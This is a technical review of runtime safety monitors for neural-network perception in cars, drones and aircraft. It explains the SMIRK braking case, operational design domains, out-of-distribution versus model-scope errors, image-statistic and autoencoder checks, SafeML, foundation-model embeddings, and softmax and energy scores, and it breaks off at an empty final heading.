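# Safety monitoring of machine-learning perception: types of monitor, how they are evaluated, and where the evaluation falls short

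## What a safety monitor for learned perception does

A safety monitor for learned perception runs alongside a neural network while a vehicle or robot operates. It checks whether the rest of the system can rely on the network's current output, and it triggers a safer behaviour when the system cannot. Cars, aircraft, drones and robots use these networks, called perception functions, to interpret signals from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), for example to locate a pedestrian or the start of a runway. Other software brakes, steers or lands based on the network's output, so a perception error can cause a collision even when every other part of the machine works as designed.

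Safety monitors are older than deep learning. Engineers have built them into critical systems under several names, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of the subject, lists safety bag, guardian agent, checker and emergency layer among them. A monitor has two parts, a detector and a reaction. The detector accepts or rejects the network's inputs or outputs. After a rejection, the reaction makes the machine slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Designers traditionally keep monitors simple because a simple component is easier to make reliable than the complicated one it checks.

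### A pedestrian brake with a monitor inside it

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents it with a complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its learned component is safe enough for its purpose. The paper limits SMIRK to very easy conditions: a rural single-lane road with clear markings, daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. Such a list of conditions is called an operational design domain (ODD).

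When the car's radar finds an object ahead, an ordinary program computes the time to collision from the relative speeds. If that time is below four seconds (about 78 metres at top speed, for an object standing still), the program sends the latest camera image to a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians. The image goes on to the monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, only if the network finds a pedestrian. Inside the cage, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a rule engine applies common-sense checks, for instance that pedestrians do not fly. The car brakes, at full power, only if the combined confidence passes a threshold.

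A monitor's position in the system determines which errors it can catch. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. It might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the network mistakes for a person. The cage acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian, and it can only cancel the braking, so it guards against ghosts but not missed pedestrians. To avoid hitting a pedestrian it might miss, SMIRK depends on the network's own accuracy (the requirements allow it to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres) and on the driver, who can still brake. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged that a driver has no chance to counteract sudden ghost braking.

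If SMIRK's cage rejects an image of a real pedestrian, it turns a correct detection into a missed one. A monitor whose alarm slowed the car could instead help with missed pedestrians, but its false alarms would make the trip slower and less comfortable, or at worst cause the needless braking that SMIRK's cage is meant to prevent.

### Why checks before deployment leave a gap

Ferreira and colleagues give four reasons why testing and debugging before deployment do not settle the safety of a learned perception function.

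Learned perception has no full specification because nobody can write down in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like. That is largely why engineers train a network on examples instead of programming it. One of SMIRK's requirements, for example, is that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. A tester can check this requirement on sample cases but cannot state it precisely enough to prove that the component meets it.

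The models are also opaque. A reviewer can trace an ordinary program's output to the line of code that produced it, but a perception network has millions of weights, and no single weight stands for a leg or a kerb. Safety engineers can't simply write rules for the network's neuron values either, because such rules reveal little about the safety of the whole system, according to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

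The variety of inputs is another difficulty. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues used eight human figures and varied each one's walking speed, direction and position over 616 scenarios. This gave 4,928 scenarios for one pedestrian on an empty road in perfect light, and each further condition, such as rain, dusk or a second pedestrian, multiplies the number. Mathematical proof could in principle replace sampling, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that proof methods for neural networks generally work only on networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when weather disturbs them.

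Developers usually split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, so the two resemble each other. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) argues that a score from such a test does not predict performance on a robot that meets other conditions. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) still found a lack of testing methods that could expose such weaknesses during development.

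Finally, networks make confident errors. Most networks attach a confidence score to each output, but errors do not reliably come with low scores, so a simple cut-off is not enough as a monitor. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems* warns that a model can give a wrong answer with 99% confidence, and Rahman and colleagues point out that this happens often when the input differs from the training data.

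All four reasons apply equally to a monitor that is itself a neural network, such as SMIRK's anomaly detector. This detector is an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images like those in its training data and rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Such a monitor departs from the tradition of keeping monitors simple, and it needs evidence of its own.

### When the measurement itself is in doubt

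A classic monitor applies a simple rule to reliable measurements. For example, a mobile robot in a factory must not collide with people. Engineers translate this aim into a rule about measurable quantities: the robot must stop when the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle, measured by laser, is no greater than its braking distance. Ignoring the delay before the brakes act, this means stopping when *d* ≤ *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the robot's speed and *a* is its deceleration. The rule is the same for any obstacle, and anyone can check it by hand.

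The rule does not carry over to a car in traffic. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distances, which are not enough to distinguish the two. A rule based on laser readings alone would stop the car for everything the laser detects, making the car nearly useless. A rule based on raw camera pixels would not work either, because a pixel value alone does not indicate an imminent collision. Only the network identifies pedestrians, so the monitor has to examine the network's input, internal activity or output.

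The same difficulty arises in control theory. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller keeps a vehicle safe, but the proof usually assumes that the controller receives the true state of the world. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes what happens when a neural network supplies the state instead. In fog, the network may misplace the lane and a correct controller may then steer the car out of it, so the proof does not cover the controller and network together.

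If a system has a second, independent source of measurements, the monitor can compare the network's output with it, much like a classic monitor. Dario and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that many vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network. In practice, systems combine both kinds of monitor. SMIRK, for example, has a rule engine that acts as a small classic monitor and an anomaly detector of the newer type. Classic monitors also remain indispensable for all the machine's other sensors.

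### Three sets of inputs

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing three sets of inputs: those the system was designed to handle, those that resemble its training data, and those the network gets right.

People write the operational design domain (ODD). The idea began in automotive safety, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted it for learned components, with limits that may concern the environment, geography or time of day. Dario and colleagues work with a camera system that locates the runway during landing. Its ODD requires clear daylight, a runway in full view, and an aircraft inside an approach cone extending out to 3 nautical miles and 4 degrees to either side. A monitor can check the aircraft's position from navigation sensors without using the image.

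An input is in-distribution if it could have come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The boundary is blurred because engineers have only samples from the training distribution. Researchers disagree about whether OOD labels make a fair test of a monitor.

The model scope belongs to one particular network. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define it formally. Let *X* be the set of all possible inputs, *f* the network, and Ω(*x*) the ground truth, that is, the correct answer for input *x*. The scope of *f* is then

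D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

and every input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope, or OMS. The perfect monitor returns 0 (accept) for each input in D_f and 1 (reject) for each input outside it. Retrain the network and the scope shifts, and the perfect monitor shifts with it. No real monitor can compute D_f in operation, since that would take the ground truth, and a system that had the ground truth would not need the network.

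For a network that draws boxes, deciding whether an output is correct also requires a tolerance. Dario and colleagues count a runway box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.7, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least 70% of the area they cover together. By this measure, their network erred on about 20% of 2,212 test images. A looser threshold, such as the 0.5 used in many applications, would enlarge the scope without any change to the network.

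Guérin and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to illustrate that a network can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones. As they brightened the test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The network still classified one cat correctly at the strongest setting, where the picture no longer resembled the training data, but it misclassified a frog in an unaltered test photograph. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images would reject the correct answer about the cat and accept the wrong one about the frog.

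The ODD differs from both of the other sets. When Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in a public runway collection, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside the approach cone. They removed the others before training because those images showed runways from positions in which the system was never supposed to operate. Such a view would be within the training distribution of a network trained on the whole collection, and the network's output might well be correct, but the input would still violate the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution and the model scope inside the ODD in their diagram, reasoning that developers should collect data to match the conditions they have specified. This is a sensible convention, but the original collection did not follow it.

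### What can go wrong with an input

In this literature, a threat is a kind of input that can, but does not always, cause the network to make an error. Ferreira and colleagues give the most detailed classification of threats, starting with errors that can occur in ordinary conditions.

In-distribution errors are wrong answers on inputs like those in training. When Ferreira and colleagues compiled their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, was wrong on about 9% of test images, even without fog, faults or strange objects. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs has no basis for flagging these errors.

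An input is novel if it belongs to none of the classes the network can assign. Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes often used for training, has no class for dogs. If a network trained on it must assign one of its classes to every part of the image, it will mislabel a dog crossing the road. The system's reaction should therefore not rely on getting a better label from another image. Novelty is less of a problem for a network that only draws boxes around pedestrians, since it can handle a dog or a cone correctly by drawing no box.

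Under covariate shift, the appearance of the input changes but its meaning stays the same. The usual examples are snow, fog, dusk and night. Ferreira and colleagues also include sensor faults, such as defective or shifted pixels and random noise, because they affect the image in a similar way. Engineers can retune a faulty sensor or switch to a spare, but fog would affect a spare camera of the same type just as much.

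Semantic shift occurs when known classes appear with unfamiliar attributes or in unfamiliar settings, such as a truck lying on its side, or people in winter coats when the detector was trained only on summer images. Noise filters and spare sensors don't help, because the image itself is good. Ferreira and colleagues mention that a detector might recognize people in coats by looking for features that stay constant, such as faces. Usage varies, and Dario and colleagues also count entirely new classes as semantic shift.

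Deliberate manipulation is the hardest threat to categorize. An attacker might, for example, paint black lines on a road so that a network classifies them as lane markings. Ferreira and colleagues put such attacks in a separate category and expect them to fool general-purpose monitors. Guérin and colleagues include them among the things researchers have meant by "out-of-distribution". Dario and colleagues list them as a source of in-distribution errors, because the changes can be too small for a person to see. SMIRK's safety case excludes attacks, in line with the automotive standard it follows.

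These categories matter more for testing than for operation. During a drive, it doesn't matter whether fog or a dirty lens caused an error, as long as the monitor catches it. But a monitor that does well on noise may do badly on overturned trucks, so Ferreira and colleagues want developers to test it against each threat the safety analysis identifies as likely.

### The detector as a yes-or-no classifier

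Most detectors compute a rejection score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score might be an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the image, or the distance between the network's internal activity and the patterns it showed in training.

In the vocabulary of monitoring, "positive" means "rejected". This invites confusion, because in object detection a positive is an object that the network reports. A SMIRK ghost is a false positive of the network, and a cage that stops it scores a true positive. Each decision of the detector has one of four outcomes, and what they cost depends on the reaction:

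| Outcome | Network output | Detector | If an alarm slows the car | In SMIRK, where an alarm cancels braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | wrong | rejects | The car slows although the network missed a pedestrian | No ghost braking |
| False negative | wrong | accepts | The car drives on towards the pedestrian | Ghost braking |
| False positive | right | rejects | The car slows for no reason | No braking for a real pedestrian |
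| True negative | right | accepts | Normal driving | The car brakes for the pedestrian |

These counts give two rates. The detection rate is the share of model errors that the detector rejects, TP/(TP + FN), and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, FP/(FP + TN). Lowering τ makes the detector stricter, so neither rate can fall, and in practice both rise. At the extreme, the detector rejects every output, which catches every error but leaves the machine unable to act. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* rules out the trivial solution of always braking to a stop by requiring that any correction interfere as little as possible. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly describes a good monitor as one that makes the system safer without making it less available.

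Even a low false alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms when a moving machine processes many images a second. SMIRK's network, for example, has to process at least ten. If nearly all its outputs were correct, a monitor that judged ten images a second with a 1% false alarm rate would reject an average of six correct outputs a minute.

Choosing a good score and threshold is difficult partly because developers rarely have examples of the errors they want to catch. Guérin and colleagues describe the common solution, a one-class classifier, which learns what normal input looks like from the network's training data and rejects inputs that differ too much from it. Their experiments suggest leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong, since otherwise the classifier learns to accept inputs that resemble known errors.

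An error detector that caught every model error would still not measure danger, because some errors are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues on an obstacle detector for cars, whose errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. If a slow-moving car fails to detect a vehicle far ahead, it still has time to detect it in the next image. Most error detectors treat all errors alike regardless of the situation, which keeps them general but also means that some of their alarms are for harmless mistakes.

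### How surveys order the field

Surveys classify these methods differently, so the same monitor can appear under different headings. Rahman and colleagues group monitors by how they find errors. Some monitors learn from past successes and failures, or from earlier visits to the same place. Others look for inconsistencies, for example between two cameras or successive images, and a third group estimates the network's uncertainty. The survey also classifies the same papers by whether the monitor reads the input, internal activations or output, and by whether it needs examples of failure for training.

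Ferreira and colleagues summarise reviews by Mohseni and colleagues that sort detectors by the kind of error they target, with headings for in-distribution errors, out-of-distribution errors and uncertainty. Ferreira and colleagues object that such surveys start from existing papers, most of which concern detection, and so cover little of the rest of a monitor. Their own survey starts from the questions a designer has to answer: which threats to address, how to turn safety aims into requirements, how to detect errors, how to react, and how to evaluate the result. They divide detection mechanisms into those built into the network and external ones, which a different team can add later, and group the external ones by the data they read.

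Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the domain that an input violates. ODD monitors check the stated operating conditions, usually with explicit rules. OOD monitors compare the input with the training data before the network processes it. OMS monitors look for signs of error in what the network has computed. This scheme puts many well-known methods in a different category from the one they were published under. If a detector reads the network's internal activity, an alarm may result from a strange input or from a poor interpretation of an ordinary one, and one cannot tell which from the alarm alone. Dario and colleagues therefore class every such method as an OMS monitor and want researchers to score it on the network's errors.

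Papers can label the same monitor differently. Outside the Box, by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, draws boxes around the values that a network's hidden layers take during training and rejects inputs whose values fall outside them. They tested it on classes held back from training, which is a test of novelty. Rahman and colleagues classify it under inconsistency, and Dario and colleagues call it an OMS monitor.

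## Checking operating conditions and sensor inputs

A monitor can check an input without using the perception network, so developers can build one even if the network's maker keeps its weights and activations secret. These monitors range from programs that make a dozen comparisons on navigation data to large neural networks.

### Rules on position, attitude and speed

The simplest ones check whether the machine is inside its operational design domain. For the runway detector of Dario and colleagues, this largely means a landing cone that limits six quantities:

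| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Satellite navigation can supply the aircraft's position, and inertial sensors its attitude. The monitor rejects the camera image if any value is outside its range, for instance if the aircraft rolls by 12 degrees. The check consists of twelve comparisons. An engineer can test each one just inside and just outside its limit, and can prove by ordinary means that the program correctly implements the table. Dario and colleagues therefore expect that such rule-based monitors can be verified and certified. The proof doesn't cover the sensors that supply the values or the choice of limits.

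The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) come from a mixture of data and judgement. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, used a drone in place of an air taxi. A neural network checks the drone's camera images for people on the landing pad, and the landing cannot start if anyone is there. They set the network's ODD at an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a fenced area of an airfield. Each limit is a proxy for a property of the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, higher speed blurs the image, a tilted camera changes a person's outline, and the fence keeps the background uniform. The drone was allowed to fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, so it could be within its own flight limits but outside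 the network's ODD.

The European regulator's definition of the ODD also allows for limits that depend on one another. For example, the ground moves faster through the image at low altitude, so a speed limit might have to be lower there.

Torens and colleagues flew the drone twelve times, eleven of them over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on several flights, such as by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. In 587 hand-labelled images, the network found 51% of the figures, and 74% of its detections were correct. Among the images within the limits, these rates rose to 87% and 96%. The limits clearly separate easier images from harder ones, but the results don't measure how much a monitor would gain in normal service, because the researchers chose how many flights would break the limits.

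On the last flight, the drone stayed well within all those limits, flying at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, but three layers of transparent adhesive tape covered the lens. No rule about altitude, speed or angle can detect that. Dario and colleagues created the same situation deliberately by adding fog, blur, noise and excess brightness to runway images while leaving the position data unchanged. Their ODD includes daylight and visibility conditions, but the image collection came without weather data, so their monitor checks only the cone. A weather sensor could fill part of this gap, but it would not detect a vehicle that hides part of the runway.

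Engineers can also train a monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) on data. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes one that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. An early warning gives the system more time to react, but a learned boundary is harder to verify than a short list of fixed limits.

### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

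To catch a taped lens, a monitor has to look at the image. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on environment perception and settled on four properties, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the mean grey value of the pixels, divided by 255. Extreme values suggest under- or overexposure.
- Saturation is the mean strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values spread. If *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*), divided by its maximum of 8. It serves as a substitute for contrast, which has no standard measure.
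- The edge amount is the share of pixels that stay at or above a value of 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The developers compute these four numbers for every training image. For each property, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and find the quantiles beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four values lies beyond these quantiles.

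Several checks together can reject more normal images than any one of them alone. Suppose each of four checks rejects 1% of normal images, independently of the others. A normal image passes all four with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so the monitor rejects 3.9%, or about 24 a minute at ten images a second. If the checks are not independent, the total can range from 1%, when all four reject the same images, to 4%, when no image fails more than one. If the designer cuts off 1% at each end of each property's curve, each check rejects 2%, and the total is 7.8% if the checks are independent.

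This arithmetic holds only for images from the same source as the training images. Dario and colleagues, who give 1% as an example threshold, ran the same four checks on their runway system, and the checks rejected about 19% of the uncorrupted test images. None of the test runways had appeared in training, and some of the images lay outside the ODD.

Separate limits also miss odd combinations. If bright training images usually contain many edges, a bright image with few edges is unusual even though both values are ordinary. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations into account:

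d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here *x* is the list of four values for the new image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the same four values over the training images. The monitor then needs a single cut-off.

On the flight with the taped lens, brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the flights within the ODD, but the edge amount was much lower. Its highest value with tape was 0.01 and its lowest without tape was 0.1, so any threshold in between would have separated the two groups. This was only one severe fault on one flight, and the other three properties, including the substitute for contrast, did not help detect it.

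Brightness, saturation and entropy don't depend on where pixels lie in the image, so shuffling the pixels would leave all three unchanged. Checks on these values can therefore reveal some kinds of covariate shift, such as fog or a failing sensor, but an overturned truck in good light would probably leave the values in their normal range.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder, the type of network in SMIRK's anomaly detector, does not require anyone to choose properties in advance. Its encoder turns the image into a much shorter code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both halves so that the rebuilt training images differ as little as possible from the originals. For an image with *n* pixel values *x*ᵢ and rebuilt values *x̂*ᵢ, a common measure of the difference is the reconstruction error

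E(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The code is too short to hold a full copy of the image, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as road at the bottom and sky at the top. An image without these regularities should come out distorted, with a large reconstruction error. Developers can choose the error threshold using familiar images kept out of training, for example by setting it at the level that only 1% of them exceed.

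The weakness is that training lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error on familiar images but does nothing to raise it on others. Much of what the autoencoder learns also applies to objects it has never seen, because edges, smooth surfaces and gradual changes of colour occur in almost every photograph. A foggy image has little fine detail to reproduce, so the autoencoder may rebuild it more accurately than a sharp image of a busy street.

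Small unfamiliar objects are also easy to miss because the error is averaged over the whole image. In the 1,280 by 960 pixel images that the drone's network takes, an unfamiliar object of 60 by 60 pixels covers 0.3% of the area. Even if the error on the object were twenty times the usual error, the average would rise by only about 6%, which could easily fall within the normal variation between images. A shorter code would make both unfamiliar and familiar objects harder to rebuild.

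Some monitors also examine the autoencoder's code, since an image that the decoder rebuilds well can still have an unusual code. Dario and colleagues cite work by Denouden and colleagues that adds the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) object to autoencoders because they are as opaque as the networks they monitor, which makes guarantees hard to establish. The paper favors a statistical comparison that an engineer can inspect.

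### Comparing a window of inputs with the training data

The comparison they have in mind is a method that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in *SafeML* (2020). It asks whether a batch of recent inputs could have come from the same source as the training data. For each measured feature, the developers store the empirical cumulative distribution function *F*, where *F*(*t*) is the share of training samples with a value of at most *t*. In operation, the monitor collects samples in a buffer, computes the same function for them, and measures the distance between the two curves. The simplest measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap:

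D = max over t of | F_train(t) − F_recent(t) |

If the distance is small, the system keeps using the network. If it is slightly too large, the monitor collects more data, and if it is much too large, the system uses an alternative or calls a human operator. The full method compares the data class by class and sorts the new samples by the network's decisions, so it partly depends on the network.

Checking a window of images can reveal gradual drift that checks on single images miss. As a lens slowly gets dirty, the distribution of brightness may shift towards the dark end of the normal range while every image stays within that range. But a window check is insensitive to a single bad frame, because replacing one of the window's *n* samples moves the curve by at most 1/*n* at any point, and so changes *D* by at most 1/*n*.

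Farhad and colleagues chose the window size using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a chosen probability. For data from a driving simulator, the analysis gave 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30% and settled on 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. With 120 samples, one bad frame changes the distance by at most 0.008. SMIRK's radar first triggers its camera network when the time to collision is four seconds, so the window could not fill with images of the pedestrian before the car reached them.

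Their results only partly support the idea. For one simple classifier, the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.083 for samples it got wrong and 0.019 for samples it got right. But when they tested the alarm, they counted a batch as wrong only if the classifier had failed on every sample in it, and as right if at least 80% were correct, which left out the harder cases in between. Even without those cases, performance was much worse when the simulated cars followed a dangerous driving style. In a second test, on photographs of traffic signs, the distance completely separated correct from incorrect classifications, but they measured it on features from the network's last layer instead of on the pixels, and most of the errors came from a sign class that they had left out of training. The original *SafeML* experiments used artificial data with two features and simulated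 network traffic, so they provide little evidence about cameras.

The best window length also depends on the statistical test. In experiments on satellite images, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that tests generally detected a shift more often with larger windows, but the Cramér–von Mises test did so consistently even with the smallest. Larger windows also added delay because the monitor took longer to collect and process the samples.

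A sequential test updates a running score after every image instead of using a fixed window, and it raises an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) runs two such scores on simulated images of an aircraft taxiing, to tell sensor noise from an airport that was missing from the training data. Over 100 trials, the method identified the right kind of change each time and raised no false alarms. The distinction is useful because a spare camera can fix sensor noise but can't help with an unfamiliar airport.

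SafeML can also check a single image by treating its pixels as the samples. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) compares the red, green and blue values of a traffic-sign photograph with those of the training images. Under the paper's formula, the monitor flags the photograph if any one colour differs significantly at the 1% level, but a sentence beside the formula requires all three to differ. Checking a single image removes the delay, but the monitor again uses only how often each colour value occurs, not where the pixels are.

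### Embeddings from large pretrained models

To detect an overturned truck, a monitor needs features that reflect what an image shows. Large vision models pretrained on vast, varied image collections provide such features. Such a model's encoder turns an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Images with similar content tend to get similar embeddings.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested four families of vision foundation models as monitors: CLIP, trained on images with text; DINO and DINOv2, trained on images alone; and Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text prompts. They ran the street scenes of the Cityscapes training set through each encoder and modelled the distribution of the embeddings. The monitor scores how well a new image fits this distribution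 and rejects the image if the fit is poor.

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the average training embedding. A Gaussian mixture describes the training embeddings as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A normalizing flow is a learned, reversible function *g* that maps the embeddings to a standard normal distribution, under which the density is easy to calculate. For an embedding *f*, the density is

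p(f) = N(g(f); 0, I) · |det J(f)|

where *N* is the standard normal density and the determinant of the Jacobian *J* corrects for how much *g* stretches or compresses space around *f*. None of these models needs unfamiliar images for training, although Keser and colleagues do use a few of them to set the final threshold.

The table below includes two of the established methods used for comparison: Energy, which uses the perception network's outputs, and GradNorm, which uses its gradients. The perception network labels every pixel of a street scene. Each figure is the percentage of unfamiliar images that a monitor accepted when its threshold let 95% of familiar images through, so lower is better. ImageNet is the smaller, older training collection.

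| Monitor | Real obstacles on the road | Objects inserted by computer | Heavy synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| GradNorm | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, mixture | 62 | 75 | 28 | 23 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 36 | 66 | 47 | 43 |
| ImageNet Swin, flow | 44 | 53 | 35 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO Swin, flow | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best combination, Grounding DINO with a flow, is far ahead on unfamiliar objects and at least close to the best on weather. Not every pretrained model has this advantage. With the ResNet-50 design, CLIP recognised unfamiliar objects better than the ImageNet version but did worse on fog and rain. The choice of score matters just as much. With the same Grounding DINO encoder, similarity to the average embedding accepted 82% of the images with inserted objects, while the flow accepted 2%. Keser and colleagues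 identified the best pair after seeing results on these datasets, but a developer has to choose before knowing what the vehicle will encounter.

Milder and more realistic conditions were also harder to detect. The best combination accepted 36% of images with light synthetic fog and 35% of images taken in real rain. The synthetic rain images show drops on the lens, while the real ones show only a wet scene.

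### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

Keser and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar images are the ones on which a perception network fails. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, which shows European streets, and ran them on street scenes from India. They then discarded the images least similar to the training data and measured performance on the rest by mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent:

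| Share of images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Similarity to the training data therefore predicts errors, but only weakly. Discarding three quarters of the images gained four to six points. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images would have rejected almost every Indian image, including those the networks handled best.

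Better features cannot remove this limit, because a monitor that uses only the input gives the same result whatever network it is paired with. If developers retrain the network to cope with fog, the monitor will keep rejecting foggy inputs until someone changes it too. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledged in *SafeML* that a classifier may be robust to some shifts, which makes the distance a poorer guide to its accuracy. Errors on in-distribution inputs are more dangerous than these false alarms, and the monitor has nothing unusual to detect in those inputs.

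In the Indian test, the monitor kept the same images for all three networks. MobileNetV3 scored 38.4 on the quarter of the images that looked most familiar, below ResNet-50's score on the whole collection.

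## Reading the network's activations and output scores

A monitor that uses the perception network's activations or output scores can give different results for different networks. Ferreira and colleagues consider this an advantage because two networks trained on the same images can react differently to a new one, so developers cannot tell from the training data alone what a particular network has learned. Most of these monitors add little computation because the network already produces these values in a single pass. However, developers need access to the network's activations or raw outputs, and they have to rebuild the monitor after retraining the network.

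Most such detectors work on a network that has already been trained. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call these detectors "training-agnostic". They use "training-driven" for methods that change how the network learns.

### Softmax and energy

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

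p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's answer is the class with the largest *p*_k. The simplest monitor rejects the answer if this largest value, called the maximum softmax probability, is too low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this monitor in 2017, and it is a common baseline for later methods. Despite its name, the maximum softmax probability is not a reliable probability, because softmax only rescales the logits and does not ensure that 90% of the answers with a value of 0.9 are correct.

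Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. If every logit rises by 8, the factor exp(8) cancels out and the result stays the same. The energy score of Liu and colleagues (2020) keeps this information:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Large logits give a low energy, and the monitor rejects inputs whose energy is too high. The reasoning is that familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Four sets of logits for a three-class network show how the two scores differ:

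| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.576 | −2.55 |
| (10, 9, 9) | 0.576 | −10.55 |
| (10, 5, 5) | 0.987 | −10.01 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.500 | −10.69 |

The logits (2, 1, 1) and (10, 9, 9) both give a softmax value of 0.576, so a softmax monitor treats them alike, while an energy monitor with a threshold of −5 would reject only the first. Multiplying (2, 1, 1) by five gives (10, 5, 5), which leaves the winning class unchanged but raises the softmax value to 0.987, so a network can become more confident without becoming more accurate. To limit this overconfidence, LogitNorm, a method Lu and colleagues describe, keeps the length of the logit vector constant during training.

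The energy score can also miss uncertainty between classes. With the logits (10, 10, 0), the network cannot choose between two classes, yet this case has the lowest energy in the table. This happens because the energy equals log *p*_max − *z*_max, where *p*_max is the largest softmax value and *z*_max the largest logit. For three classes, log *p*_max lies between −1.10 and 0, so the energy depends mainly on the largest logit and hardly at all on its lead over the others.

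Several methods modify these scores:

- ODIN divides the logits by a constant, called a temperature, and slightly alters the input image, in order to widen the gap between the softmax values of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
- ReAct cuts off unusually high activations in the last hidden layer before the network computes its logits, and any score based on logits can then follow.
- ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the logits with a measure of how far the activations depart from the main directions in which the training activations vary.

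Ferreira and colleagues found that output scores had shown promise against unfamiliar, degraded and manipulated inputs but seemed worse at detecting the network's actual errors. This is partly because the energy score, ODIN and ReAct all come from research on out-of-distribution detection, a task that Lu and colleagues distinguish from finding wrong answers on familiar inputs.

### Distances between activations

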